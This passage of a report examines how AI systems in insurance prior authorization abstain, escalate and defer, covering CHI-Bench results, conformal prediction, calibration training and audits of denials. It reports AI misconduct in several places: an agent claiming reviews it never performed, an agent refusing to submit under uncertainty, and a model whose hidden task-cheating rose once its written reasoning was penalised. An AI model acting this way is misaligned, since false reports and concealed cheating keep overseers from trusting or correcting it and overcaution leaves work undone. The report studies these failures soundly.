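Such consistent failure seems to be common. In the CHI-Bench simulation mentioned earlier (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, *χ-Bench*, 2026), agents attempted each of 25 insurer tasks three times. Claude Opus 4.6 passed ten tasks every time, failed 14 every time and had mixed results on only one. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on nine, so repeated runs would probably expose more of its mistakes. A model can fail a task in a different way each time, so these figures don't prove that Opus 4.6 kept giving the same wrong answer. Opus 4.6 also cost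 an average of $6.47 per attempt across the benchmark, so five runs would cost about $32 per request.

Models can also be too lenient when asked to check their own answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026), models marked answers to medical questions, including some of their own. Four of the five models that had written answers marked their own more generously than unrelated models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points.

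#### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. The insurer takes past requests with known right answers and notes the probability that the model gave each right answer. It then picks a cutoff *c* that about 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new request *x*, the system keeps every answer *y* that reaches the cutoff:

C(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ c}

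Suppose the cutoff is 25%, and the model estimates a 45% chance that the hip patient's request should be approved, a 35% chance that it should be pended and a 20% chance that it should be denied. The set contains approval and pend. Since it has more than one answer, the system sends her request to a human.

If new requests resemble the old ones, the sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. But the system would itself decide only the requests whose sets contain a single answer, and its error rate on those could be higher than 10%. Suppose the only possible answers are approve and deny, and 500 of 1,000 requests get a set with both. Those 500 sets always contain the right answer, so all 100 of the permitted misses could fall among the other 500 requests, an error rate of 20%.

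The 90% is also an average across patients. The sets could contain the right answer for 850 of 900 routine requests and only 50 of 100 unusual ones. An insurer can set a separate cutoff for unusual cases if it has enough of them with reliable answers. If it treats its own past decisions as the right answers, the guarantee covers only what the insurer would have decided, including its wrongful denials.

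The size of the set can also be a poor measure of missing information. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice medical questions and found that adding "abstain" to the list of answers generally enlarged the sets much more than deleting important facts from the question did. In coverage review, the size of the set might depend more on how many options the software offers than on whether the therapist's assessment is missing. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not expose for its reasoning models when the researchers ran their tests.

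### CHI-Bench

CHI-Bench is the public test that most closely resembles an insurer's work. Each insurer task gives an AI agent an invented patient, simulated insurer software and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The agent acts as every reviewer the case needs, including the medical director, so it can issue denials that a system limited to approving or referring cases could not. The right outcome is approval in nine tasks, denial in ten, a pend in five and "coverage not required" in one. To pass, the agent must reach the right outcome, assess the criteria correctly, cite the policy and produce any letter the case requires.

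In May 2026, Chen and colleagues reported results for 30 combinations of model and agent software, with models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the insurer tasks, passing 41.3% of its attempts. A healthcare worker who had not helped build the benchmark tried five insurer tasks and passed four, which suggests the tasks are feasible, though five is a very small sample.

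The agents did worst when the right answer was to wait for more information (a "pend"). Across all 30 combinations, they passed 31% of attempts that should have ended in approval, 17% of those that should have ended in denial and 3% of those that should have ended in a pend (about 14 of 450). Part of this gap comes from the peer-to-peer calls, which agents handled fairly well and which can't end in a pend. Without those tasks, the rates are 24%, 8% and 3%. The 3% comes from only five tasks, and it understates how often agents recognised that something was missing, because an agent can choose to pend and still fail for another reason, such as a bad letter.

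Agents failed more often when policies had more criteria, passing 28% of attempts on tasks with up to five criteria and 6% on tasks with ten or more. An insurer could therefore send a request to a human whenever the policy has many criteria, without needing a confidence score.

#### Timeouts and abstentions

Chen and colleagues labelled 921 failed attempts across the whole benchmark, or 15.6% of all failures, "abstain-or-stuck". The label makes the agents sound more cautious than they were, because nearly half of these attempts ran out of time after 30 minutes. The rest included endless loops and cases closed too early as well as refusals to act. The researchers treat the category as a reliability problem.

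When a system deliberately abstains, it alerts a human that a case needs attention and, ideally, explains why. A timeout may not alert anyone, so the hip patient's request could miss its deadline, which counts as a denial.

Agents can also fail to detect that they haven't finished a task. In one attempt at a cataract surgery request, Grok 4.3 confidently described the nurse's review and the medical director's sign-off but had not used the insurer's software at all. When the researchers gave agents all 25 insurer tasks in one session, GPT-5.5's pass rate fell from 32% to 2.7% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.3% to 1.3%. The agents opened many cases at once and left most of them unfinished. An insurer can largely avoid this by giving an agent one case at a time.

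AI systems can also be too cautious. When preparing requests for a doctor's office, GPT-5.5 sometimes kept checking the handbook and refused to submit when it was uncertain. It did slightly better with both main parts of the handbook removed, because it then submitted its work and the graders accepted it. But on the insurer tasks, removing the operating instructions cut its pass rate from 32% to 17.3%.

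#### Newer models

Later models have not clearly done better. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, September 2026) reports new runs of CHI-Bench in which Claude Opus 4.8, unaided, passed only 8% of the insurer tasks, far below the earlier result for Opus 4.6. A general set of working rules raised this to 16%. With a checklist for each case, based on the relevant policy and published standards but not on the answer key, the model passed about 39%. Claude Opus 5 passed 36% (nine of 25) with the same kind of help.

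With 25 tasks, an 8% pass rate means two passes, so the comparison with Opus 4.6 is shaky. The gain from the checklists is more informative because it suggests that many failures came from not knowing what a complete review had to contain, which an insurer could spell out for each policy. Johnson and Naimi also tried choosing among five attempts based on consistency. With checklists, this raised the pass rate from 68% to 84% on the doctor's-office tasks but only from 39% to 44% on the insurer tasks, a gain of about one task.

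The choice of grader also makes the scores somewhat less certain. Chen and colleagues used a Claude model to grade part of each attempt. When they regraded three combinations with GLM-5.2, a model from another company, Opus 4.6's score across the whole benchmark fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%. Neither paper covers models released in the last three months, which may do better.

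### Tests of medical abstention

Medical exam questions test a narrower skill, but they make it easier to see whether a model abstains when it should. Machcha and colleagues had a language model delete important details from questions and then gave other models the option to abstain. Human annotators checked a sample and judged that abstaining was right for 78% of the altered questions. The models abstained on only 13% of those.

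When the models abstained, the annotators agreed with them 71% of the time. The paper concludes that models rarely abstain unnecessarily, but this is true mainly because they rarely abstain at all. The annotators would have agreed with random abstentions on these questions 78% of the time, so the 71% is no evidence that the models chose well. It is also only weak evidence that they chose badly, because the percentages could come from as few as 49 questions and seven abstentions.

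Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning consistently helped, and turning on the Qwen models' reasoning mode made them abstain slightly less often. The models tested included GPT-4.1, which is now old. Newer models were much better at spotting undecidable cases in later tests by Watanabe's team, at least when they could reason before answering.

Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians and nine models mark answers to 3,800 German exam-style questions as correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of the answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models that agreed most with the physicians' consensus, never abstained in 19,000 answers each.

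Gemini 3 Flash never abstained. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, it agreed with their consensus 87.8% of the time, almost as often as individual physicians agreed with their colleagues' consensus (88.3%). But it gave no warning in the roughly 12% of cases where it disagreed. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, but hardly more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Sending those cases to a human would have added work without catching many of the hard questions.

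The doctors' pattern is less impressive because they also rated the difficulty of the questions. A neurologist who knows little about skin disease may rate a question about it as hard and abstain for the same reason. The models used their lowest reasoning settings, which may have made them either more cautious or less.

### Escalation when the facts change

An insurer also needs to know whether a system changes its action when the file changes. Zheng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 40 invented healthcare situations, each in two wordings and five versions. The model had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. For example, it should handle a routine request to refill a thyroid drug, ask for the dose if it is missing, and escalate if a late message reports symptoms of too much thyroid hormone. Because the versions differ in only one respect, a drop in accuracy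 can be traced to the change that caused it.

The table shows how often three of the five models chose an acceptable action. The researchers had told them to check for these problems and had said that a missed escalation was worse than a needless one.

| Version | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and clear | 97% | 91% | 53% |
| Important fact missing | 69% | 28% | 97% |
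| Outdated summary added | 94% | 94% | 42% |
| Sources in conflict | 78% | 12% | 84% |
| Warning sign arrives late | 88% | 81% | 78% |

Qwen3-4B would have looked reliable if the test had used only complete files. Gemma-3-4B was cautious about almost everything, so it would have looked excellent on a test where every file was missing facts. But it got barely half of the clear cases right, and an insurer that used it would pend many requests that were ready for approval.

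#### Scoring missed escalations

The benchmark gives one point for correctly escalating or correctly not escalating, subtracts one for a needless escalation and subtracts five for a missed one. Of the 320 situations in the final test, 100 needed escalation. Qwen3.5-9B caught 68 of these, missed 32 and needlessly escalated four of the other 220, so its average score was

(68 + 216 − 4 − 5 × 32) / 320 = 0.375.

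Escalating every case to a human would score (100 − 220) / 320 = −0.375, which is better than two of the five models scored when choosing which cases to escalate. Qwen3-1.7B scored −0.82 and Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.69.

The result depends heavily on the five-to-one weighting, which is small compared with the earlier example, where a wrongful denial cost 200 times as much as a review. If the penalty for a missed escalation were 20 points, Qwen3.5-9B would score −1.125, while escalating everything would still score −0.375. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that either ratio reflects real clinical harm.

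#### Near misses and fixed rules

Models often detected the danger but responded too weakly. Qwen3.5-9B requested clarification in 29% of the cases it should have escalated. Gemma-3-4B flagged two potassium results as dangerously inconsistent, but abstained with 95% confidence and alerted nobody. An insurance system would make the same mistake if it kept requesting records from the hospital when the hip patient's case already needed a doctor's judgement.

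Instructions to be careful did not reliably help. With them, Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68% of the cases that needed escalation, up from 52%, but Gemma-3-4B escalated only 52%, down from 64%, because it more often asked for clarification instead.

Adding simple rules worked better at first. Software looked for phrases suggesting missing facts, conflicts or medical danger and used them to override the model. The five models missed 12% to 24% of the necessary escalations with these rules, compared with 32% to 97% without them. Rules that ignored the model's confidence did at least as well.

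The alert rules depended on exact wording. In a separate check, they caught all 30 listed phrases but none of the 30 paraphrases. For example, "does not match" triggered an alert, but "is inconsistent with" did not. One rule mistook "pharmacy, lot number" for a mention of a numb arm because those words contain "arm" and "numb". An insurer could reasonably use such rules to catch obvious problems, but faxed notes from hundreds of hospitals will contain many unlisted phrases.

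The largest of the five models has 9.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and one author wrote all the reference answers without a clinician's review. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the method, which an insurer could apply to a larger model using reference answers from its own independent doctors.

### Whether benchmarks reveal anything about insurers' systems

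An insurer could fairly object that none of these tests examined its own software, which may handle only knee scans under a single policy and may have been refined for years. CHI-Bench tests a general-purpose agent on a whole review and can fail it over one citation. The other tests use exam questions or small models that an insurer would be unlikely to choose. The best agent's 41.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often a real insurer's recommendations are right.

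The objection would be stronger if insurers published the accuracy of their own systems, which they rarely do. For instance, Cohere Health's claim that its models are more accurate than humans is based on the company's own audits. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told Healthcare Dive that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Some states are setting up sandboxes to test healthcare AI, which might eventually supply some of that proof.

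General-purpose models are also moving into insurers' work. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) lists Cigna Healthcare and CVS Health among the organisations OpenAI is working with on agents that click and type in existing software. The work covers authorization requests, though the main example is a clinic preparing a request for an MRI scan, not an insurer deciding one.

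Older and simpler tools have this problem too. A fixed rule can't signal doubt unless someone wrote that into it, and naviHealth's sworn description of nH Predict mentions no margin of error. Without published results, there is no good reason to assume that deployed systems detect their own errors better than the models in these tests. The benchmarks identify failures an insurer should look for, though they can't supply its error rate. These failures include rarely pending a case and reporting the same confidence whether or not the therapist's assessment is in the file.

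### Unequal effects on patient groups

A system that stops answering when its confidence is low can become more accurate on average while leaving some patients no better off. The table shows what could happen with 900 requests from patients with detailed records and 100 from patients with sparse ones.

| | Detailed records | Thin records | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when it answers everything | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |
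| Errors when it answers only if confident | 14 of 700 (2%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 28 of 770 (3.6%) |

The overall error rate falls by two-thirds, but the error rate for patients with thin records goes from twice that of other patients to ten times. Abstaining helps a group only if the system is less confident when it is wrong about that group. If the model has learned that a thin record usually means a mild problem, it may be confidently wrong about a seriously ill patient whose clinic writes short notes.

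*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in five image and text datasets. Letting models abstain could raise average accuracy while widening existing gaps between groups, and for some groups more abstaining lowered accuracy. The gaps grew especially when a model relied on a misleading shortcut. None of the tasks was a coverage decision, but the same arithmetic applies, and an insurer's model could plausibly learn to use the short file as a shortcut. Models that were about equally accurate for every group before they abstained did not have this problem, which suggests fixing the accuracy gap before relying on abstention.

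Even if the AI system can only approve a request or refer it to a human, a reviewer who sees a confident "criteria not met" would have no reason to check a file with little information more carefully than a detailed one.

Insurers may also underestimate the gap if they judge the software by successful appeals. Patients with household incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial, according to research cited in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that help patients obtain care. Suppose the software causes 100 wrongful denials among richer patients and 100 among poorer ones, and 15 of the richer patients and five of the poorer ones appeal and win. The insurer's records would show a third as many errors for the poorer patients, and recalibrating the software on those records would make it more confident about denying them.

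## Training a system to abstain and defer

An insurer can train its software to withhold a recommendation when it is likely to be wrong. The training needs example requests labeled with the right answers, and the insurer's own records are a poor source of those labels.

### Where the right answers come from

The easiest training labels to obtain are the insurer's past decisions. Suppose it denied 1,000 requests last year and 200 of those denials were wrongful. A model that reproduced all 1,000 would look perfectly accurate even though a fifth of its denials were wrong. The problem can grow after launch because, as Mello and colleagues point out, the models behind these tools learn from the outputs that staff accept. If a hurried reviewer accepts "criteria not met" for the hip patient, the model gets that mistake as another example of a correct denial.

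Successful appeals can correct some of the labels. But if patients appealed and won in only 30 of the 200 wrongful cases, the other 170 would still be labeled correct and would make up 17.5% of the remaining 970 denials. A successful appeal can also lead to a wrong label. If the hip patient wins because the therapist's assessment arrived after the denial, the right answer for the original file was to pend it. A model trained to approve that file would learn to overlook a missing assessment. And if the insurer habitually turns down valid appeals, those denials will stay labeled correct too.

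External reviewers are independent of the insurer, so their decisions make better labels, but the cases they review are unrepresentative. In Medicare Advantage, they receive only denials that a patient appealed and the insurer then upheld. Their decisions are a good check on those denials, but a model trained only on them would have no examples of ordinary requests.

The best labels would probably come from a new panel of clinicians who judge a random sample of requests, including approved ones. They would read each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without seeing what the insurer decided, and apply Medicare's criteria rather than the insurer's past practice. They could also answer "pend" or "the criterion is ambiguous", which a model can't learn from a record of approvals and denials. If two of three clinicians would approve a stay, the insurer can keep the split as the label,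 so that the model learns to give approval a probability of about 67%.

Paying three doctors $100 each per file to read 5,000 files would cost $1.5 million. At the 2024 denial rate of 7.7%, a random sample of 5,000 would include only about 385 denials, so the insurer should sample denials more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards. The doctors could still share a bias, but it won't be one that saves their employer money.

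### How the scoring sets the threshold

Suppose the training gives a model 1 point for a right denial, 0 for escalating and −k for a wrong denial. If the chance that a denial is right is q, denying earns on average

q − k(1 − q).

This is more than 0, the score for escalating, only if q > k / (1 + k). With k = 1, the model should deny whenever it is more than 50% sure. With k = 199, it needs to be more than 99.5% sure.

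The figure of 199 follows from the invented costs used earlier. Compared with escalating, a correct denial saves a $100 review. A wrong denial also saves the $100 but does $20,000 of harm, for a net loss of $19,900. That loss is 199 times the saving, which is equivalent to the earlier 0.005 threshold. Approvals need a separate penalty. A wrongful approval has a net cost of $1,900, so k is 19 and the model should be 95% sure before approving.

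Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". That amounts to setting k to zero, so a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason models keep making things up. In their comparison, a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise similar model that admits uncertainty.

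Two hypothetical systems both correctly answer 700 of 1,000 requests. System A escalates the other 300, while System B guesses, getting 180 right and 120 wrong. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for mistakes, B scores 880 and A scores 700. If each mistake loses k points, A still scores 700, but B's score falls to 640 when k = 2 and to −23,000 when k = 199.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they doubt that adding a few tests for made-up answers will help while the main ones still reward guessing. An insurer that chooses between vendors by comparing accuracy also rewards guessing, and will tend to buy system B.

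Kalai and colleagues also show that some errors come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many coverage limits are just as arbitrary, such as a plan paying for 12 sessions of knee therapy rather than 15. Software should look these limits up, since it can't deduce them.

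### Learning to defer

Under the scoring rule above, escalating earns 0 no matter who takes over the case. Learning to defer replaces that 0 with a measurement of how well the reviewer does. David Madras and colleagues worked on the idea in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020. In the usual setting, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), there is one model and one human, and the rule comes from stored cases for which both the right answer and the human's decision are known. An insurer could train such a system as follows:

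1. It collects files with a panel's answer and a separate decision by one of its own reviewers.
2. The model proposes an answer to each file, and a deferral rule assigns the file to the model or the reviewer.
3. A file that the model keeps adds to the total cost if the model was wrong. A file that goes to the reviewer adds to it if she was wrong, and also adds the cost of her time.
4. The training adjusts the model and the rule together to bring the total down, and repeats the process many times.

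Because the model and the deferral rule train together, the model can concentrate on the files it will handle itself. The rule can also differ from one based only on the model's confidence. Suppose the software is wrong on 2% of knee scans, 20% of nursing-facility stays and 30% of requests for a rare drug, while a general reviewer is wrong on 5%, 10% and 40%. A confidence rule would probably escalate the stays and the drug requests. A learned rule would escalate only the stays, because the reviewer is wrong even more often than the software on the drug requests.

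That is a bad result for the patient who needs the drug, and the obvious remedy is a specialist. Later versions of the method allow several experts. An insurer with an approve-or-refer design would also have to let the software keep only the requests it would approve.

#### Reviewers' records are already distorted

Step 1 requires a separate decision by the reviewer. An insurer's ordinary records are a poor substitute, though a tempting one, because the reviewer usually saw the software's recommendation before deciding, so automation bias has already affected her measured accuracy.

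Suppose the software is wrong on 20 of 100 requests, and a reviewer working alone would be wrong on 10. When she can see the software's recommendations, she follows 12 of its mistakes and makes three of her own, so the records contain 15 errors. If her time costs as much as six errors, the total for human review is 16 based on her independent work. That is less than the software's 20, so the rule escalates the requests to her. Based on the records, the total is 21, so the rule leaves the requests to the software. Human review looks like a waste of money in the records because the insurer designed the screen to show her the recommendations.

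The problem gets worse if the insurer also treats her final decision as the right answer. The 12 mistakes she followed then count as correct, and the software seems to be wrong on only 11 requests (the eight she overruled and her own three mistakes). To avoid this, the insurer needs at least a sample of decisions made with the recommendation hidden. It should then keep the recommendation hidden in daily work, or the reviewer will be less accurate than the rule assumes.

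#### When reviewers are busy

A learned rule may also send more cases than the reviewers can read. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a reviewer's accuracy changes with the amount of work she has already done, and sets upper and lower limits on her workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and Mever, 2026) allows for clinicians who are available only during their shifts and whose accuracy changes over time.

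A reviewer with time for only one more case should choose the one where denial without review would do the most expected harm, which isn't always the least certain case. For example, a scan might have a 50% chance of meeting the rules, and a wrongful denial would cost $1,000. A nursing-facility stay might have a 30% chance, and a wrongful denial would cost $20,000. Denying the scan without review does $500 of expected harm and denying the stay does $6,000, so the reviewer should read the file on the stay.

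A shortage of reviewers can lower the confidence threshold for denying coverage. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when experts have limited capacity, the cost of deferring depends on the state of the system. If reviewers are so busy that each extra review displaces one worth $1,000, a review effectively costs $1,000, k falls from 199 to 19, and the software may deny at 95% confidence. An insurer could therefore lower the threshold by employing fewer reviewers. A full queue should lead to more approvals or more hiring, and the training should rule out denial as a way to clear it.

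*To Defer or Not to Defer?* also addresses the problem that a deployed system receives human decisions only on the cases it escalates, often after a delay. If it stops escalating knee-scan cases, it gets no more evidence about whether it handles them well. Sending a small random share of them to reviewers anyway would continue to provide that evidence.

### Training language models to express doubt

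Telling a language model about the penalty for a wrong answer does little to make it abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models medical, science and maths questions, allowed them to abstain, and stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. These models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and newer ones may respond better.

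Mohamadi and colleagues then used the +1, 0 and −k rule to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions, receives a score for each attempt and gradually shifts towards responses that score well. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 25,600 multiple-choice medical questions with different values of k, and tested them on 4,183 others.

| k | Confidence needed | Decided share | Accuracy on decided questions | Wrong answers among all questions |
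|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 0.9% |

The models behaved much as the formula predicts. Each version trained with a penalty was more accurate on the questions it answered than its threshold required. Accuracy on answered questions also rose for longer patient descriptions from a US medical exam, from 52.5% with no penalty to 85.7% with k = 5.

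The version with k = 5 left about 93% of the questions to someone else and was still wrong on one in eight of those it answered, far from the one mistake in 200 that automated denials would require. A larger model would have more medical knowledge and could answer more of the questions itself.

To check whether the models were abstaining on their likely errors, Mohamadi and colleagues gave the skipped questions to the version that always answers. On the medical questions that the k = 1 version skipped, the always-answering version was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 50.1% overall. In a similar maths test with a different small model, the figures were 33.6% and 88.5%. The models therefore tended to skip harder questions in both subjects, but the tendency was much weaker in medicine, possibly because a model can detect a contradiction in its own algebra, whereas a wrongly recalled fact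 about a drug looks just like a correct one. Coverage review includes many questions that depend on reasoning and many that depend on recalled facts.

An insurer will want a stricter threshold for a nursing-facility stay than for a routine scan. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one maths model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

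#### Training the confidence score

A more flexible approach is to train the model to state an accurate confidence and let the insurer apply a different threshold to each service. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score each answer as

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, its average reward is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. If it boasts 95%, the average falls to about 0.24. Any other figure also earns less than the honest 60%.

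Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining two paragraphs, many with one or both paragraphs removed, which makes the task a fair stand-in for reviewing an incomplete file. With training on correctness alone, the gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) was 37 percentage points, and the confidence score was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new reward reduced the gap to 3 points and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone.

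On six sets of questions unlike the training material, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the model trained on correctness alone and 40 for the untrained model. The training still helped, but a 21-point gap is far too large for a system that has to tell 95% from 99.5%. An insurer would need to train the system on its own kinds of cases and test it again whenever a coverage policy changes.

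The squared penalty is too lenient on overconfidence near certainty. A model that should report 95% confidence but reports 99.5% loses only 0.002 points on average, the same as if it had reported 54.5% instead of 50%. For a coverage system, the first mistake is much more serious. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a logarithmic score, which gives log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported confidence. Under that score, the average loss from the first mistake is about 17 times the loss from the second.

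Damani and colleagues warn that adding a logarithmic score to the reward for correctness can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than a real attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence. They report better calibration that carried over to new tasks, and their tests included medical exam questions. However, their model's confidence is a whole number from 0 to 10, so it cannot express a value between 90% and 100%, such as 99.5%.

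Researchers have also begun to train models' confidence in their answers to questions about medical images. *CARE* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for matching its confidence to its correctness improved both accuracy and calibration.

#### Saying what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to abstain and name the missing information. In its medical example, other models assumed unstated details and chose a diagnosis, while the trained model pointed out that they were missing. Another language model, o4-mini, graded the explanations, and its grades matched those of human annotators in 86 of 100 sampled cases. That is decent agreement, but an insurer would still have to check the grades, as it would any other labels.

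Yang and Wu (2026) show in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* why pending and escalating need separate training. They presented 50 invented patients to three recent models, each patient with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence in turn, for 200 cases in all. The models, which had no special training for the task, could diagnose, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. In 137 cases, they did not all choose the same action. When all the evidence was already available, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half of the cases, while GPT 5.6 Terra did so in 2%.

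After choosing its extra item, Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 57% after receiving a random one. The difference was statistically borderline, and the chosen items did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. In coverage review, the equivalent would be software that requests the therapist's assessment, then decides more often without being right more often. If pending and escalating both score 0, training does not reward a model for choosing correctly between them. An insurer could subtract a little from the score for each pend, and more for a pend that yields no useful information.

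### How trained abstention can fail

#### Escalating everything

With k = 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model abstained on 99.6% of questions. This was sensible because answering required 91% confidence, and no version of the model reached 91% accuracy. With k = 199, the required confidence rises to 99.5%, so such a model should not recommend any denials.

Errors in the labels can have the same effect on a much better model. Suppose a random 1% of the panel's answers are wrong. Even a perfect model would be marked wrong on 1% of its denials, and with k = 199 its average score on them would be 0.99 − 1.99 = −1, which is lower than if it escalated every case. Few panels of doctors are likely to be right 199 times in 200, so it may be impossible to train a system to the standard that automated denials require. For approvals, where k = 19, up to 5% of the labels can be wrong before escalating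 every case scores higher, which is a practical reason to prefer approve-or-refer.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because the model sees no disagreement to learn from and becomes confident.

#### Escalating only what is cheap

The training reward has to count the harm from wrong denials, or the patients whose files take longest to review will be the least likely to get human review. Suppose a scan file takes five minutes to review, a nursing-facility file takes an hour, and the software is wrong on 10% of each. If the model is rewarded for the number of mistakes reviewers catch per hour, it will escalate the scans, because a reviewer can check twelve of them in an hour. But if a wrong denial does $500 of harm for a scan and $20,000 for a nursing-facility stay, an hour spent reviewing scans prevents about $600 of harm, while an hour spent on a nursing-facility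 file prevents about $2,000.

#### Moving the threshold later

An insurer can undo careful training without changing the model. Lowering the threshold for denials from 99.5% to 95% may require editing only one number in a settings file, but it means accepting up to one wrong denial in 20 instead of one in 200.

It can also pass a question from model to model until one answers. Mohamadi and colleagues present this as a benefit. When their most cautious maths model abstained, they passed the question to progressively less cautious ones. Abstentions fell from 34% to almost nothing and correct answers rose from 63% to 90%, but wrong answers rose from 2.8% to 10%. That may be a good trade for maths homework, but in the hip patient's case it would mean that after a model trained to escalate had abstained, her case went to a model trained to guess.

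#### Stated doubt that doesn't match behaviour

The reasons a model gives for abstaining can be misleading. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions on logic puzzles, and in 59% of them the model mentioned effort or time, for example by saying that the puzzle was taking too long. A reviewer who received that explanation with an escalated file would learn nothing about what to check.

Training that targets a system's wording can widen the gap between what it writes and what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating on the task fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Similarly, an insurer that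 penalised hedging in its software's case notes, perhaps to make them easier to read, could get more confident notes without more reliable recommendations.

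## Auditing denials and escalations

A system can wrongly deny care even when its case notes sound confident, few people appeal and a doctor signs every letter. Someone has to check the decisions to find out whether this is happening. Insurers' critics more often cite the overturn rate, but it covers only appealed denials.

### What overturn rates leave out

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of the 11.5% of denials that reached an appeal. The share of all denials that they reversed was therefore

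0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 9.3%.

Out of every 1,000 denials, insurers reversed about 93, upheld 22 and never reconsidered the other 885. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 were correct, to about 98%, if none were. Even this range assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right.

Appealed denials are probably not typical. Doctors may focus on appealing the strongest cases, which would leave fewer mistakes among the rest. But some patients don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know how, and their denials could be wrong as often as the appealed ones.

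An insurer's strategy also affects its overturn rate. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that losing at independent review hurts a plan's star ratings, Medicare's public quality scores. If few patients appeal, reversing their denials costs the insurer little. These incentives may partly explain why the 2025 overturn rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage but, according to KFF, only 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace, neither of which has automatic independent review. The lower rates don't show that those insurers' first decisions were better.

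The table uses KFF's summary of two federal reports on care after a hospital stay. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

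Insurers reversed a similar share of all denials in the three categories, although nursing-facility denials look more than twice as bad as the others when judged by overturn rates on appeal. Nobody knows how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

#### Reversals after new records arrive

When a denial is reversed after new records arrive, an auditor has to judge the denial against the original file and ask separately whether the insurer should have looked for the missing records.

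A denial reversed after new records arrive may still have been wrong based on the original file. In a 2019 case, an insurer refused a CT scan for a woman with endometrial cancer and reversed itself five weeks later, after her doctor appealed and sent more information. Doctors working for the health department's inspector general found that the original request had contained enough information to justify the scan.

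### The alleged 90% error rate of nH Predict

The 90% error rate alleged in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is an overturn rate. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) counts reversals on internal appeal and by administrative law judges. It makes the allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they can't yet support with direct knowledge.

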